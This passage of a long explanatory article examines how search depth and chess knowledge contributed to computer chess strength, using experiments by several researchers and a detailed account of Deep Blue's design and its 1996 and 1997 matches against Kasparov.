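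Newborn's formula correctly predicts that the rating gain shrinks with depth, but it may underestimate how much. Between six and 12 plies, Crafty's rate of move changes in those level positions fell by 28 per cent, while the rating gain in Heinz's Fritz matches fell by 47 per cent. The comparison is rough because Crafty and Fritz are different programs.

Rybka changed its chosen move less often than Crafty at every depth. Guid and Bratko thought this was probably because Rybka had the better evaluation function. A program that evaluates positions well is more likely to pick the right move early, so deeper searches have less to correct. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, though, because the two programs also had different search code, and searching 12 plies may not involve the same work in both. When Guid and Bratko revised the article for a journal, they added a third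 program, Shredder, and kept the same conclusion.

### Changing the knowledge instead

Other experiments held the search fixed and changed the program's knowledge. Schaeffer (1984) was early to try this, running matches between programs with different amounts of chess knowledge to learn which knowledge was useful and whether a program could have too much. Slowing a machine down, as Hsu's team later did with a chess chip, or running an old program on a new computer changes the search and holds the knowledge fixed.

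In 1990 Hans Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Carl Ebeling ran a test of this kind on Hitech. They made Lotech, a version of Hitech with less knowledge, and played six depths of each machine against all the others, in 66 pairings of 16 games each. Lotech gained 232 points per ply and Hitech 195. If both figures were accurate, searching five plies deeper with both machines would have taken 185 points off whatever lead Hitech's knowledge gave it. That fits the idea that search can make up for missing knowledge, but the two gains differ by only 37 points per ply, and 16-game matches are even less reliable than Thompson's.

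In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko avoided the problem of measuring knowledge by choosing an endgame in which perfect knowledge exists. White has a king and a rook, Black has only a king, and a database gives the exact number of moves to checkmate for each of 28,056 positions. The researchers added random errors of a chosen size to these numbers to control the quality of the evaluation function as precisely as the depth of the search. White then played out 25,233 positions using the altered numbers, against a Black that always defended perfectly.

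With a typical error of a quarter of a move, White played almost perfectly without any search. With larger errors, searching deeper improved White's play up to a depth that depended on the size of the error, and made hardly any difference beyond that. When the typical error was five moves or more, White could not force mate within the 50 moves allowed, however deep it searched. Extra search therefore helped most when the knowledge was moderately accurate.

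The plateau comes partly from the experiment's design. The researchers also added errors to positions in which Black was already checkmated, and they didn't let the search recognise mate for itself. A normal program can recognise mate from the rules, and no position in this endgame needs more than 32 plies to reach it, so a normal program that searched all 32 would play perfectly without an evaluation function.

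In the same experiment, searching deeper did little to make White's estimates more accurate, and often made them worse, even as White's play improved. Suppose three moves each lead to mate in exactly five, but the damaged estimates are 4, 5 and 6. White picks the lowest, so its estimate is one move too low. This optimistic error is similar across the alternatives, so it mostly preserves their order, which is all White needs to choose a move. Once the researchers subtracted the shared error, the estimates did improve with depth.

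Sadikov and Bratko (2006) followed this up in *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again* with very deep searches of chess endgames. They confirmed that searching deeper brings diminishing returns, and found that a program's knowledge affects when the returns start to diminish. According to Guid and Bratko, this happens earlier for programs with better evaluation functions.

### The trade-off curve

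These results are easier to combine on a graph with knowledge along one axis and search along the other. Each point is a possible program, and a curve joins programs of equal strength, so moving along it trades search for knowledge or the reverse. Junghanns and Schaeffer describe the curve's two ends. Perfect knowledge makes search unnecessary, and a search to the end of every game makes an evaluation function unnecessary. The rook endgame is small enough to reach both ends, but full chess isn't, so every real chess program sits between them.

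The slope of the curve shows how many plies a given piece of knowledge can replace. It varies along the curve because the value of an extra ply depends on how deeply the program already searches and how much it knows. This matters to a programmer because knowledge usually takes time to compute, which leaves less time for search.

An addition to the evaluation function might gain a program 50 points at a fixed depth but halve its speed. With an effective branching factor of 6, halving the speed reduces the search depth by about 0.39 of a ply. By Heinz's figures for Fritz, that reduction would lose about 62 points for a program searching between five and six plies, but only about 32 for one searching between 11 and 12. The addition would therefore weaken the shallow program but strengthen the deep one, provided it still gained 50 points at the greater depth. Schaeffer's question of whether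 a program can have too much knowledge thus has no single answer, since a term that weakens a program on a slow computer may strengthen it on a fast one.

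## How did Deep Blue choose its moves?

Deep Blue's designers avoided most of this trade-off by building the evaluation function into a chip. A chip can check many features of a position at once, so extra chess knowledge took up space on the chip but hardly slowed the search. The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips, attached to an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, or nodes. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine in enough detail to follow one of its moves from start to finish.

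One example is Deep Blue's 37th move, as White, in the second game of the 1997 match. Chess notation letters the board's columns, or files, from a to h and numbers its rows from 1 to 8. Deep Blue could move its queen to b6, where it would threaten a pawn, or its bishop to e4, a quiet move that kept Black's pieces cramped. It chose the bishop move. In *Chess*, a newspaper column written during the match, Hartston (1997) reported that everyone had expected the queen move and called the machine's choice "a very human sort of decision".

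### Three layers of search

Before each search, the master node set the weights of the evaluation function to suit the current position and loaded them onto the chips. Deep Blue then searched in rounds, each a ply deeper than the last. The master handled the early rounds with its own 16 chips, because there was too little work to share.

In later rounds, Hsu writes, a 12-ply search was split across three layers. The master searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 nodes, including the master, then searched four plies further, which produced about a thousand times as many. The nodes passed these positions to the chips, which searched the last four plies, followed captures and some checks until the position was quiet, and scored it. The scores then went back up through the layers.

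The two software layers examined less than one per cent of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the search depth. Programmers put most of the complicated search rules in the software because they could change it at any time. They could adjust the chips' settings but not add to their design.

Each chip generated moves with a grid of 64 circuits, one for each square. To find a capture, the grid traced the lines of attack from all the moving side's pieces and picked the most valuable enemy piece they reached. It then traced the lines back from that piece to find the least valuable attacker. The chip therefore tried a pawn capturing a queen before a queen capturing a pawn, which provided the good move ordering that alpha-beta depends on. Each position took about ten clock cycles of 40 to 50 nanoseconds, so a chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second.

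The chips had no transposition table, so they could search a position again where the software would have recognised it. The builders kept the chips' searches shallow partly for this reason. If a chip's search ran past 8,000 positions, or three to four milliseconds, the chip's node stopped it and divided the work in software.

### How fast it was

IBM's web page *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions per second. The builders' figures show how much that speed varied.

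| Measurement | Positions per second |
|---|---|
| One chip | 2–2.5 million |
| All 480 chips with no time lost | about 1 billion |
| Highest sustained speed in the match | 330 million |
| Typical quiet position | nearly 200 million |
| Match average, searches over one minute | 126 million |
| Typical position with long forcing lines | about 100 million |

The advertised figure is therefore typical of quiet positions, although Hsu also called it the average in slides from a 1998 talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. At 126 million positions a second, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions, rather than the 40 billion Hsu gave elsewhere. With an effective branching factor of 6, the difference is only about a third of a ply.

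The machine lost much more by dividing the search among so many chips. When chips search different moves at the same time, they may examine positions that alpha-beta would have let a single chip skip. To limit this waste, Deep Blue usually finished searching the first move in a position before sharing out the others, but this left some chips waiting. The master node was also a bottleneck because the other nodes communicated only through it.

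Deep Blue's builders found that 24 chips searched about 18 times as fast as one in quiet positions, an efficiency of 75 per cent, but only about seven times as fast in positions with many deep forcing lines. They had only indirect evidence for the full 480-chip machine, and estimated its efficiency at 12 per cent in quiet positions and 8 per cent in tactical ones. By that estimate, the full machine searched about 38 to 58 times as fast as one chip. With a branching factor of 6, this let it search a little over two plies deeper than one chip could, while perfect efficiency would have added about 3.4 plies.

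The original plan was much more ambitious. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) expected to use up to 1,024 faster chips at 30 per cent efficiency and to search about a billion positions per second. They estimated that they needed about 150 million per second to catch up with Kasparov. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, was about 350 rating points weaker than him, and they added 200 because he had studied its games. At roughly 200 points for each extra ply, making up 550 points would take about three more plies, which meant searching 216 times as fast as Deep Thought's 700,000 positions per second.

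Deep Blue's match average fell a little short of that estimate, which was rough anyway because it left out diminishing returns and any improvement in the evaluation function or in how the machine chose which lines to extend.

### Spending speed on forced lines

The builders wanted to use this speed to look further down some lines than others. Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, a strong human player who had clearly looked further ahead than the machine in the lines that mattered. But the builders also wanted what they called "insurance" against simple errors, so Deep Blue searched every line to a minimum depth and then searched further where moves were forced.

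A forcing move, such as a check or a threat of mate, leaves the opponent few good replies. Ideally, the program would search two plies further for every forcing move and its forced reply, but this makes the tree grow so fast that the search effectively never ends. Deep Blue therefore kept a running total of credit for each side. A side earned credit, in quarters of a ply, when its move was forced. If its total rose above two plies, the program extended the line by the excess, rounded up to a whole ply, and subtracted the same amount from both sides' totals, without letting either fall below zero.

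Suppose White gives a series of checks, and each forced reply earns Black an invented 1.25 plies of credit. The first reply doesn't extend the search. The second brings Black's credit to 2.5, so the program searches one ply further and reduces the credit to 1.5. The third brings it to 2.75 and adds another ply. An isolated check therefore makes little difference, but a long series can take the search far past its normal depth. Taking credit from both sides keeps the search under control when White's and Black's moves are both forced.

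Several things could earn credit:

- **One good move:** The side had one move much better than all the others. Two or three good moves earned less.
- **One legal move:** The side had no choice at all, usually because it was in check. This could earn a full two plies.
- **A threat:** The program let one side pass and searched to see whether that side quickly lost something. A threat of mate earned more than a smaller threat.
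- **A move the opponent had just made possible:** The program gave credit for a good reply that had not been available a turn earlier, in case the opponent was preparing a combination.

The program also gave more credit near the start of a line than near its end, to resolve moderately deep threats quickly without making the search tree too large.

Finding out whether a move was forced took extra searches, because the program had to check the alternatives. In the builders' experiments, this selective search typically reduced the full-width depth by two plies. Deep Blue still averaged 12.2 plies in three minutes, so it could presumably have reached about 14 without the selective search. If each ply multiplies the work by at least four, two more plies would have taken at least 16 times the work, which means at least fifteen-sixteenths of the machine's effort went into the selective search. IBM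 attributes Deep Blue's strength to "brute force computing power", which describes the 12-ply minimum well but leaves out the selective search.

The record of move 37 shows the selective search at work. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, reproduced the machine's log for the move in a forum discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* The builders separately searched the same position on Deep Blue Jr., a one-node version, to measure the depth. The table combines the log with their measurements. Scores are in hundredths of a pawn, and the last column includes the builders' estimate of how far the chips extended the search.

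| Round | Preferred move and score | Seconds elapsed | Minimum depth in software | Maximum depth in software | Estimated maximum depth, with chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Queen to b6, 53 | 9 | 5 | 15 | 21–31 |
| 10 | Queen to b6, 55 | 33 | 6 | 17 | 23–33 |
| 11 | Bishop to e4, 37 | 182 | 7 | 20 | 26–36 |
| 12 | Bishop to e4, 37 (unfinished) | 199 | 8 | 23 | 29–39 |

In round 11 the queen move's score fell from 55 to 32, and the bishop move replaced it. A fall of 15 points or more also let the program spend more than its normal time on a move, so that it wouldn't have to play one just as it found a problem with it.

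Hyatt argued that the choice was not mysterious, because Deep Blue had searched deeply enough to find that the queen move did not really win a pawn. He ran the position on Crafty using much newer hardware, and it also switched from the queen move to the bishop move. The log supports his explanation, because the evaluation function stayed the same while the search got deeper. But the bishop move scored only five hundredths of a pawn higher, so a small change in the evaluation weights might have kept the queen move ahead.

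### Eight thousand features

Deep Blue's evaluation function added up the values of the features it found in a position. A fast part took one clock cycle and covered the most valuable and easily computed features, including the pieces and the squares they stood on. A slow part took 11 cycles to scan the board file by file for features such as king safety, pinned pieces and weak pawns.

A chip skipped the slow part of its evaluation when the fast score was already so high or low that the remaining features were unlikely to matter. A full-width search reaches many such positions because it tries every move, including blunders. Hsu estimated that in 60 to 90 per cent of the final positions in a 12-ply search, one side is ahead by more than a pawn. At normal depths, only about 15 per cent of positions needed the slow part.

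The chip could recognise about 8,000 features, but they were not 8,000 separate chess ideas. The builders sorted them into 38 groups, and each group could contain hundreds of variations on one idea. One group, "rooks on files", accounts for 384 entries. A rook is usually stronger on a file without pawns in its way, so the chip checked five things for each side on every file:

| What the chip checked | Possible answers |
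|---|---|
| Whether an enemy pawn stood on the file | 2 |
| How well the enemy could block or resist the rook | 4 |
| Whether one of the side's own pawns stood on the file | 2 |
| How many rooks the side had there that were not behind its own pawns | 3 |
| How close the file was to the centre | 4 |

These answers give 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations. White and Black had separate tables, each with one entry per combination. The entry contained a basic value, which the chip added directly to the score. If the file was next to the enemy king, the chip also multiplied the basic value by a number between 0.5 and 2 and added the result to its king-safety calculation. The multiplier depended on whether the two kings had castled on the same side of the board. The chip then scaled down the king-safety total as pieces left the board, since an exposed king is in less danger when few pieces remain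 to attack it.

As an example with invented values, suppose two rooks on an open file near the enemy king have a basic value of 24 hundredths of a pawn and a multiplier of 1.5. The score rises by 24, and the king-safety calculation gains another 36 (24 × 1.5) before the reduction for missing pieces.

The builders added an exception for a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn. Such a capture would move the pawn to another file and open the file it left, so the chip treated the pawn as "semi-transparent" and gave the rooks behind it about half their value on an open file. If two rooks were worth 24 points on the open file, they would get about 12 while the pawn was still there. Without the exception, the program would score the rooks as blocked except in lines where White had already made the capture, which would bias it toward capturing too early.

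Campbell and his colleagues call this rule critically important in game 2. They don't name the moves it affected, but it fits Deep Blue's play on the a-file. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Deep Blue had placed both rooks behind its a-pawn by move 25 and did not capture with the pawn until move 36. People had built part of this plan into the chip, although Hartston wrote at the time that human players know the plan, while Deep Blue had "worked it out from first principles".

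People also set most of the weights by hand, with help from two automatic tools. The first varied selected weights and flagged for closer inspection those that did not settle on stable values. The builders then substantially changed the features for king safety, piece mobility and rooks on files. The second tool compared positions to tune the weights for the pawns sheltering a king, and showed that the hand-set values were too low. The builders raised them before the 1997 match and had some evidence that this improved play.

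The chip makes it hard to credit hardware and knowledge separately. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the chip's work on one position, so the same evaluation function would have made an ordinary program very slow. Without the special hardware, the team might have had to leave out much of the knowledge in that function. *Deep Blue chip talk* (Fotland, 1998), a set of notes on Hsu's talk, reports that evaluation took up about two thirds of the chip's area, and Hsu wrote in his slides that "Chip speed is secondary".

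### Moves prepared in advance

Deep Blue took some of its moves from an opening book instead of searching for them. Grandmasters, mainly Joel Benjamin, who worked full-time with the team, chose the book's roughly 4,000 positions by hand, and Deep Blue checked each one overnight. The team favoured positions that Deep Blue played well and prepared openings specifically for Kasparov, but none of those openings came up in the match.

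When a position was not in this book, the machine consulted an "extended book" built from 700,000 grandmaster games. The machine gave each known move a bonus or penalty based on factors such as how often grandmasters had played it, how strong they were, how recently they had played it and how well they had done. The bonus could reach half a pawn. The machine would choose a move with a 10-point bonus unless the search rated it more than 10 points below the best alternative. If one move's bonus was much larger than the others, the machine could play that move immediately.

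In game 2, Deep Blue's first nine moves came from the opening book and the next eight came automatically from the extended book. The extended book also gave small bonuses to the two moves after that. One of them advanced the a-pawn to a4, and the rooks later lined up behind it.

For endgames, Deep Blue had databases of every position with five or fewer pieces, counting pawns, and some with six. Each entry recorded only whether a side had a lost position. The databases had little effect on the match. Deep Blue came close to needing them only in game 4, and its chips had enough built-in knowledge to recognise the draws that could have arisen there.

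### What changed between the matches

Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. The builders decided its search was good enough and spent most of the next 15 months designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function. They added features to deal with problems seen in the Kasparov games and in practice games against Benjamin, who had beaten a smaller version of the machine 2–0 before the first match.

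They also made it easier to respond to an opponent during a match. The magazine article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* says programmers could not adjust the 1996 version's weights between games. Hsu confirms that they adjusted the weights between games in 1997.

| | 1996 machine | 1997 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 36 | 30 |
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second, each chip | 1.6–2 million | 2–2.5 million |
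| Positions per second, whole machine | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
| Evaluation features | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Groups of features | 32 | 38 |
| Repeated positions | Not detected by the chip | Detected by the chip |
| Weights changed between games | No | Yes |
| Code for dividing the search | Original | Largely unchanged |
| Result against Kasparov | Lost 4–2 | Won 3½–2½ |

The chips' combined capacity grew by a factor of about 2.8, but the machine's actual speed only doubled. One would expect this shortfall when much the same code divides the work among more than twice as many chips. Doubling the speed added about 0.4 of a ply, by the earlier calculation.

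The evaluation function is harder to compare. Its number of features grew by at least a quarter, but that count doesn't include the old features the team redesigned or the weights it corrected. A single new rule could also matter more than hundreds of table entries.

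## Did Deep Blue beat Kasparov by speed or by chess knowledge?

Deep Blue gained both speed and chess knowledge between its loss in 1996 and its win in 1997, so the two results don't show which gain mattered more. Some of the people close to the match who gave an answer had a stake in the question. IBM sold the kind of supercomputer that held the chess chips, and an IBM public relations manager quoted in Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* called chess "the perfect model for taking parallel processing and understanding it". The builders had spent years on the chess program, and according to Halfhill's *Searching for Deep Blue* (1997), they resisted the brute-force explanation, which seemed to diminish that work.

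### The case for speed

In promotional text quoted by Simon and Munakata, IBM called the supercomputer and its custom chips "the power behind Deep Blue" and mentioned expert knowledge only as an addition. Seirawan credited the machine's calculating ability and thought a human defeat was inevitable, whether in 1997 or 2007.

Halfhill made the fullest case that speed decided the match. IBM estimated that Kasparov could examine about three positions a second, or 540 in the three minutes available for an average move. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion in that time, which would have taken Kasparov about 380 years. Halfhill acknowledged that IBM had improved the software, that Kasparov couldn't study the machine's earlier games, and that he seemed to play below his best. But the machine had previously lost at half the speed, and Halfhill concluded that doubling the speed "made the difference".

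His evidence was the project's history. The first version examined 50,000 positions a second in 1985 and the last examined 200 million, 4,000 times as many. That is about 12 doublings, only one of which came between the two matches. The record is a good reason to think that speed brought the machine close to Kasparov's level, but we can learn little from it about the final year, when IBM also changed much else.

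According to Fotland, Hsu estimated in his 1998 talk that a machine needed to search about 13 plies to beat Kasparov. He put Hitech at 9, Deep Thought at 10 and the Deep Blue prototype, the team's machine until 1995, at 11. If each ply multiplies the work by 4.5, going from 11 plies to 13 takes about 20 times the speed. Halfhill gives 6 to 7 million positions a second for the team's 1991 machine. In 1997, Deep Blue averaged 126 million in its longer searches, about 19 times as many, so it had roughly the speed that Hsu's estimate required.

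Hsu's slides for the talk include a chart of ratings against search depth, starting with Belle at four plies. Using such a chart to estimate the depth needed to beat Kasparov assumes that each extra ply keeps raising the rating by about as much as the early ones did. Heinz's matches with Fritz contradict that assumption. Hsu also wrote that speed "appears to be a necessary condition" but might not be enough. Deep Thought had played like a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, where a human opponent had time to learn its mistakes and exploit them.

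### The case for knowledge

Simon and Munakata argued by elimination. They estimated Deep Blue's effective branching factor at four or five, so doubling its speed could add only a fraction of a ply. With a branching factor of 4.5, the calculation is:

extra depth = ln 2 / ln 4.5 = 0.693 / 1.504 = 0.46 ply

If each ply is worth 241 rating points, the equivalent of the 80 per cent score in self-play, the extra depth is worth about 111 points. Simon and Munakata thought this modest gain in search couldn't explain the change that grandmasters saw in Deep Blue's play, and concluded that most of the improvement must have come from knowledge. They pointed to a large opening book, better scoring of the positions where the search stopped, and an ability to recognise different kinds of position and weigh their features differently. A bishop, for example, may be worth more with one arrangement of pawns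 than with another.

But 111 points would almost have closed the gap with Kasparov. Deep Blue's score of 2 out of 6 in 1996 corresponds to a rating 120 points below his, and adding 111 points would have raised its expected score to 2.9. It scored 3½ in 1997, so on these figures the doubled speed could account for more than half of the improvement.

The figure of 111 is probably too high, because self-play exaggerates the value of extra depth and that value falls as searches get deeper. If a ply was worth only the 84 points that Heinz measured for Fritz between 11 and 12 plies, doubling the speed added 39 points and raised the expected score to 2.3. The argument for knowledge is much stronger on that assumption, but it depends on how much an extra ply helped Deep Blue against Kasparov, which nobody measured.

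The grandmasters' impressions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Move 37 of game 2 did more than any other move to persuade people that the machine understood chess. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) quotes Kasparov saying that it showed "a very human sense of danger". The machine's log shows that it ranked a queen move first until its eleventh round of search, which it completed after 182 seconds. A machine with the same evaluation function and half the speed would have needed about six minutes to get that far, and might have run out of time first. The move that looked like better judgement may therefore have depended on faster hardware.

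The builders' testimony favours knowledge more clearly. In *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), Campbell told AI Business that the team had doubled the machine's speed but had also "added a lot more knowledge about chess", and that Kasparov could no longer use the tricks that had worked in 1996. Hsu said in his talk that the evaluation function was the key to success. Schaeffer and Plaat, who were outside the project, also thought the biggest advance was in the evaluation function. They noticed fewer and less serious errors than in 1996, although they counted the extra speed as a cause too.

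Even if Simon and Munakata were right, they explained only what changed in one year. With its 1997 knowledge but its 1985 speed, Deep Blue would have searched about 5½ plies less deeply, and it's hard to imagine it beating Kasparov. Simon himself had made a similar point after the first match, in February 1996. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said that when he predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. He could credit speed for the level the machine had reached and knowledge for its improvement the following year without contradicting himself.

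In their 2001 account of Deep Blue, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu considered its large search, selective extensions and complex evaluation function all critical. If Deep Blue would have lost without any one of these, each could be credited with the whole win, and the credits would add up to far more than 100 per cent.

### What twelve games can show

All these arguments assume that Deep Blue improved a good deal between the matches. As a rough check on that assumption, the calculation below applies the Elo formula to the two match scores. It does not come from any of the writers above.

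| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's wins, draws and losses | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Score | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| Standard error of the score | 15.2 percentage points | 14.0 percentage points |
| Rating relative to Kasparov | −120 | +58 |
| Standard error of the rating | 119 | 100 |

The standard error of each score comes from the spread of the six results. Near these scores, one percentage point corresponds to seven or eight rating points, which gives the standard errors in the last row. The gain from 1996 to 1997 is about 179 points (120 + 58, with the one-point difference due to rounding). Its standard error is √(119² + 100²), or about 155.

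The 95 per cent range therefore runs from a loss of about 125 points to a gain of more than 480. It is consistent with no improvement, with the 39 or 111 points that doubled speed might have added, and with a much larger gain from knowledge. Distinguishing a true gain of 179 points from one of 111 would take about 120 games in each match. The range is itself approximate, because six games are too few for the usual formulas to be accurate.

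After Deep Blue lost the 1996 match, Hsu told Horgan that there is "always an element of chance" and that the same machine might win next time. If Deep Blue had not improved, and its chances in each game had matched its 1996 results of one win, two draws and three losses, it would still have won a six-game match about 9 per cent of the time. With a gain of 111 points, and draws as common as they were over the two matches, its chance of winning would have been about 36 per cent.

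From the 1997 result and Kasparov's rating of about 2815, Hsu calculated that Deep Blue had performed at about 2875. He added that he couldn't take the figure too seriously, because this version of Deep Blue had played only six games, all against Kasparov.

### One slow chip against ordinary programs

Games against other computers come closer to separating the effect of speed from that of the rest of the machine. Early in 1997 the team tested one chess chip against two of the best commercial programs, which ran on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro PC. The chip ran at 70 per cent of its normal clock speed, and a hardware fault cut its efficiency to between a tenth and a fifth of normal, so it searched at only 7 to 14 per cent of its proper speed. That was about as fast as the fastest commercial program. The chip won all ten games.

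From the ten wins, Hsu concluded with about 95 per cent confidence that the slowed chip was at least 200 Elo points stronger than the programs. The Elo formula gives a player with a 200-point lead an expected score of 76 per cent. If no game ended in a draw, such a player would win ten in a row with probability 0.76^10, or about 6 per cent, so ten wins suggest a lead at least that large.

The team then played 30 more games, using either one chip or Deep Blue Jr., the one-node version. Over all 40 games, the chess chips scored 38 points, or 95 per cent. That would put them 300 to 500 rating points ahead of their opponents, depending on the rating formula. But the chips had a speed advantage in some of these games, so the first ten are a better test of what the machine could do without it.

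Hsu warned that the rating from these games had "no bearing on the real playing strength". The commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses, and the chips repeatedly exploited the same ones. In his talk, he attributed the ten wins to the team's work on avoiding the typical weaknesses of chess programs. This supports the idea that the added knowledge helped, but the lead might have been much smaller against an opponent without those weaknesses.

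The ten games don't completely isolate knowledge either. The chip and its opponents used different search code as well as different evaluation functions. They examined similar numbers of positions, but the chip did more computation on each one. At Hsu's upper estimate of 40,000 instructions per position, a 180 MHz processor that completed one instruction per cycle could do the chip's work on about 4,500 positions a second, while the slowed chip examined at least 140,000. Running the same evaluation on the PC would therefore have reduced its search depth by two to three plies. At 200 points a ply, that is about as much as the whole lead. Fotland recorded Hsu's estimate as 10,000 instructions, which would make the reduction one and a half to two plies.

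Deep Blue Jr. also played the grandmasters who worked on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. It outscored them by more than three to one, which Hsu said put its rating above 2700 and made it one of the world's ten best players. Weaknesses in commercial programs couldn't have inflated this result, but the grandmasters may not have been trying their hardest. Joseph Hoane, the team's programmer, said in 1996 that grandmasters "don't give you their best unless there's money on the line".

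### Two comparisons with Fritz

Two comparisons with Fritz, a commercial program, seem to point the other way. In May 1995 the Deep Blue prototype entered the world computer championship in Hong Kong as the favourite but lost to Fritz, which ran on a PC with a 90 MHz Pentium. Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* lists Fritz as champion and the prototype third among 24 entrants, half a point behind. Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveiled its Deep Blue chess supercomputer prototype 30 years ago today* (2025) presents the loss as brute force failing to overcome a well-prepared opening book and chess knowledge.

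A few days after the event, Hsu gave a more detailed explanation in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC* (1995). Fritz reached a known opening position by an unusual order of moves. The prototype's game database contained that position and showed that castling was bad, but the opening book the team had automatically generated from the database ended just before that point, so the machine castled. Later it chose a pawn move that might have saved the game, but the phone connection failed before the move counted. After a restart, the machine didn't have enough time to find the move again.

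The old chips also couldn't detect repeated positions. Hsu thought a chip with this ability would have avoided castling, because the move allowed Fritz at least a draw by repetition. The 1997 chip corrected this fault.

Hsu wrote that the prototype had "pretty much clobbered Fritz in test games", and before the last round he gave the prototype about a 90 per cent chance of winning the event. His account is partisan, but a single game after a lost connection is poor evidence that Fritz was stronger. It is better evidence that opening preparation could decide a game against a much faster machine. The team drew the same lesson and decided to take its opening book more seriously.

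The second comparison comes from Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018), he describes preparing for a match against Deep Fritz planned for 2001. He went through the 1997 games with Fritz running on his laptop and found, to his surprise, that it "was simply playing better than Deep Blue". Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the choice depended on calculation, and usually a slightly better one when it depended on positional judgement.

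If Kramnik was right, a program could match Deep Blue a few years later with far less speed, so Hsu's target of 13 plies wasn't a fixed requirement. That wouldn't show that knowledge made up the difference, because Fritz's programmers had also improved its search. Kramnik was also comparing individual moves from one short match, and Deep Blue never played his version of Fritz. Hsu's ten games were real contests, but they were against the commercial programs of early 1997, so both reports may be accurate.

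### Kasparov's part in the result

A match score depends on both players, and several strong observers attributed the result more to Kasparov's failings than to Deep Blue's strength. Schaeffer and Plaat believed Kasparov played the better chess but failed to use his opportunities. Kramnik thought Kasparov was still "a much stronger player" than the machine. Seirawan, although he emphasized calculation, also said that Kasparov had prepared poorly and hadn't understood Deep Blue's weaknesses.

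Kasparov had little to study before the rematch. He told Doggers, in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, that he had insisted on seeing the machine's games, but the contract covered only games from official competitions, and Deep Blue had played none since the first match. So he prepared for computers in general, planning to avoid early confrontations, play slowly and wait for positional mistakes. This plan worked in game 1, which he won, but not after that. It also led him to choose openings he rarely played. In 1996, by contrast, he had lost the first game, found weaknesses in the machine's play and won three of the next five.

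In game 2 Kasparov chose a closed position, which programs usually handled badly, but Deep Blue outplayed him and he resigned on move 45. Analysts soon found that he could have forced a draw by checking the king repeatedly. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the drawing line was slightly too deep for Deep Blue's search to find. Kasparov told Doggers that he would have tried it against a person but assumed that the machine couldn't have missed it, so he gave up half a point by overestimating its calculation.

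The game affected him for the rest of the match. He couldn't see how a machine that found move 37 could overlook a draw, and he suggested that people had helped it. Twenty years later he withdrew the suspicion. *Kasparov thinks deeply about his battle with a machine* (2017), a review of his book about the match, quotes him on whether Deep Blue had cheated: "my answer is now 'no.'" Games 3, 4 and 5 were draws. He missed at least one win in game 4, and later said he had missed another in game 5.

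Game 6 began the day after game 5, and Kasparov had told his trainers that the match was over. On his seventh move he pushed a pawn to attack a knight, a move that normally comes later in that opening. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn and a lasting attack on his king. Seirawan, in *1997 Rematch*, calls the sacrifice a well-known trap. Kasparov then moved his queen instead of taking the knight at once, a known mistake that had lost every game in Seirawan's database. He resigned after 19 moves.

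Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played two moves in the wrong order, but Kasparov told Doggers that he "just believed it would never take on e6", the square where Deep Blue sacrificed its knight. His team had seen a commercial program retreat the knight in this position. But Deep Blue didn't have to judge the sacrifice, because the move was in its opening book. Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters who helped IBM, said that the team had examined the position the morning of the game. Hsu and Benjamin said the move had been in the book for weeks, and Illescas later deferred to Benjamin. On either account, the decisive move came from people's preparation rather than from faster chips or the new evaluation function.

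Changing these two losses to draws greatly changes the improvement that the match seems to show:

| 1997 match | Deep Blue's score | Rating relative to Kasparov | Gain over 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As played | 3½ | +58 | 179 |
| With a draw in game 2 | 3 | 0 | 120 |
| With draws in games 2 and 6 | 2½ | −58 | 62 |

If both games had been draws, Kasparov would have won the match. Deep Blue's gain would then have been 62 rating points, which is between the low and high estimates of the gain expected from doubling its speed. The extra speed alone might therefore explain the improvement, without any contribution from chess knowledge.

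Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch later that year. IBM refused and retired the machine. Ten more games would have reduced the standard error of the 1997 machine's rating from about 100 points to about 60. To separate the effects of speed and chess knowledge, IBM would also have had to run the old evaluation function at the new speed and the new one at the old speed.

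## How much of chess progress came from faster computers?

Ordinary chess programs are fairly easy to test at both slow and fast speeds, though nobody did this with Deep Blue's two evaluation functions. A PC from 2010 can run a program from 1995, and a tester can imitate a slower machine by giving a program less time. Suppose an old program is rated 2400 on an old PC, and a new program is rated 3200 on a new one. If the old program reaches 2700 on the new PC, the tester credits 300 of the 800 points, or 37.5 per cent, to the faster machine and the rest to software. "Software" here means everything in the program, so its share includes both better search and better chess knowledge.

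Programmers and researchers have applied this method and others to much the same history. Their estimates of hardware's share of the progress range from 23 to 88 per cent.

### Two versions of Crafty

Robert Hyatt, writing as "bob" in *Final results* (2010), compared a 1995 version of his program Crafty with the then-current one. Each version played two runs of about 30,000 games against the same opponents. The new version came out about 360 points stronger, and faster hardware can't explain any of that difference because both versions ran on the same computers.

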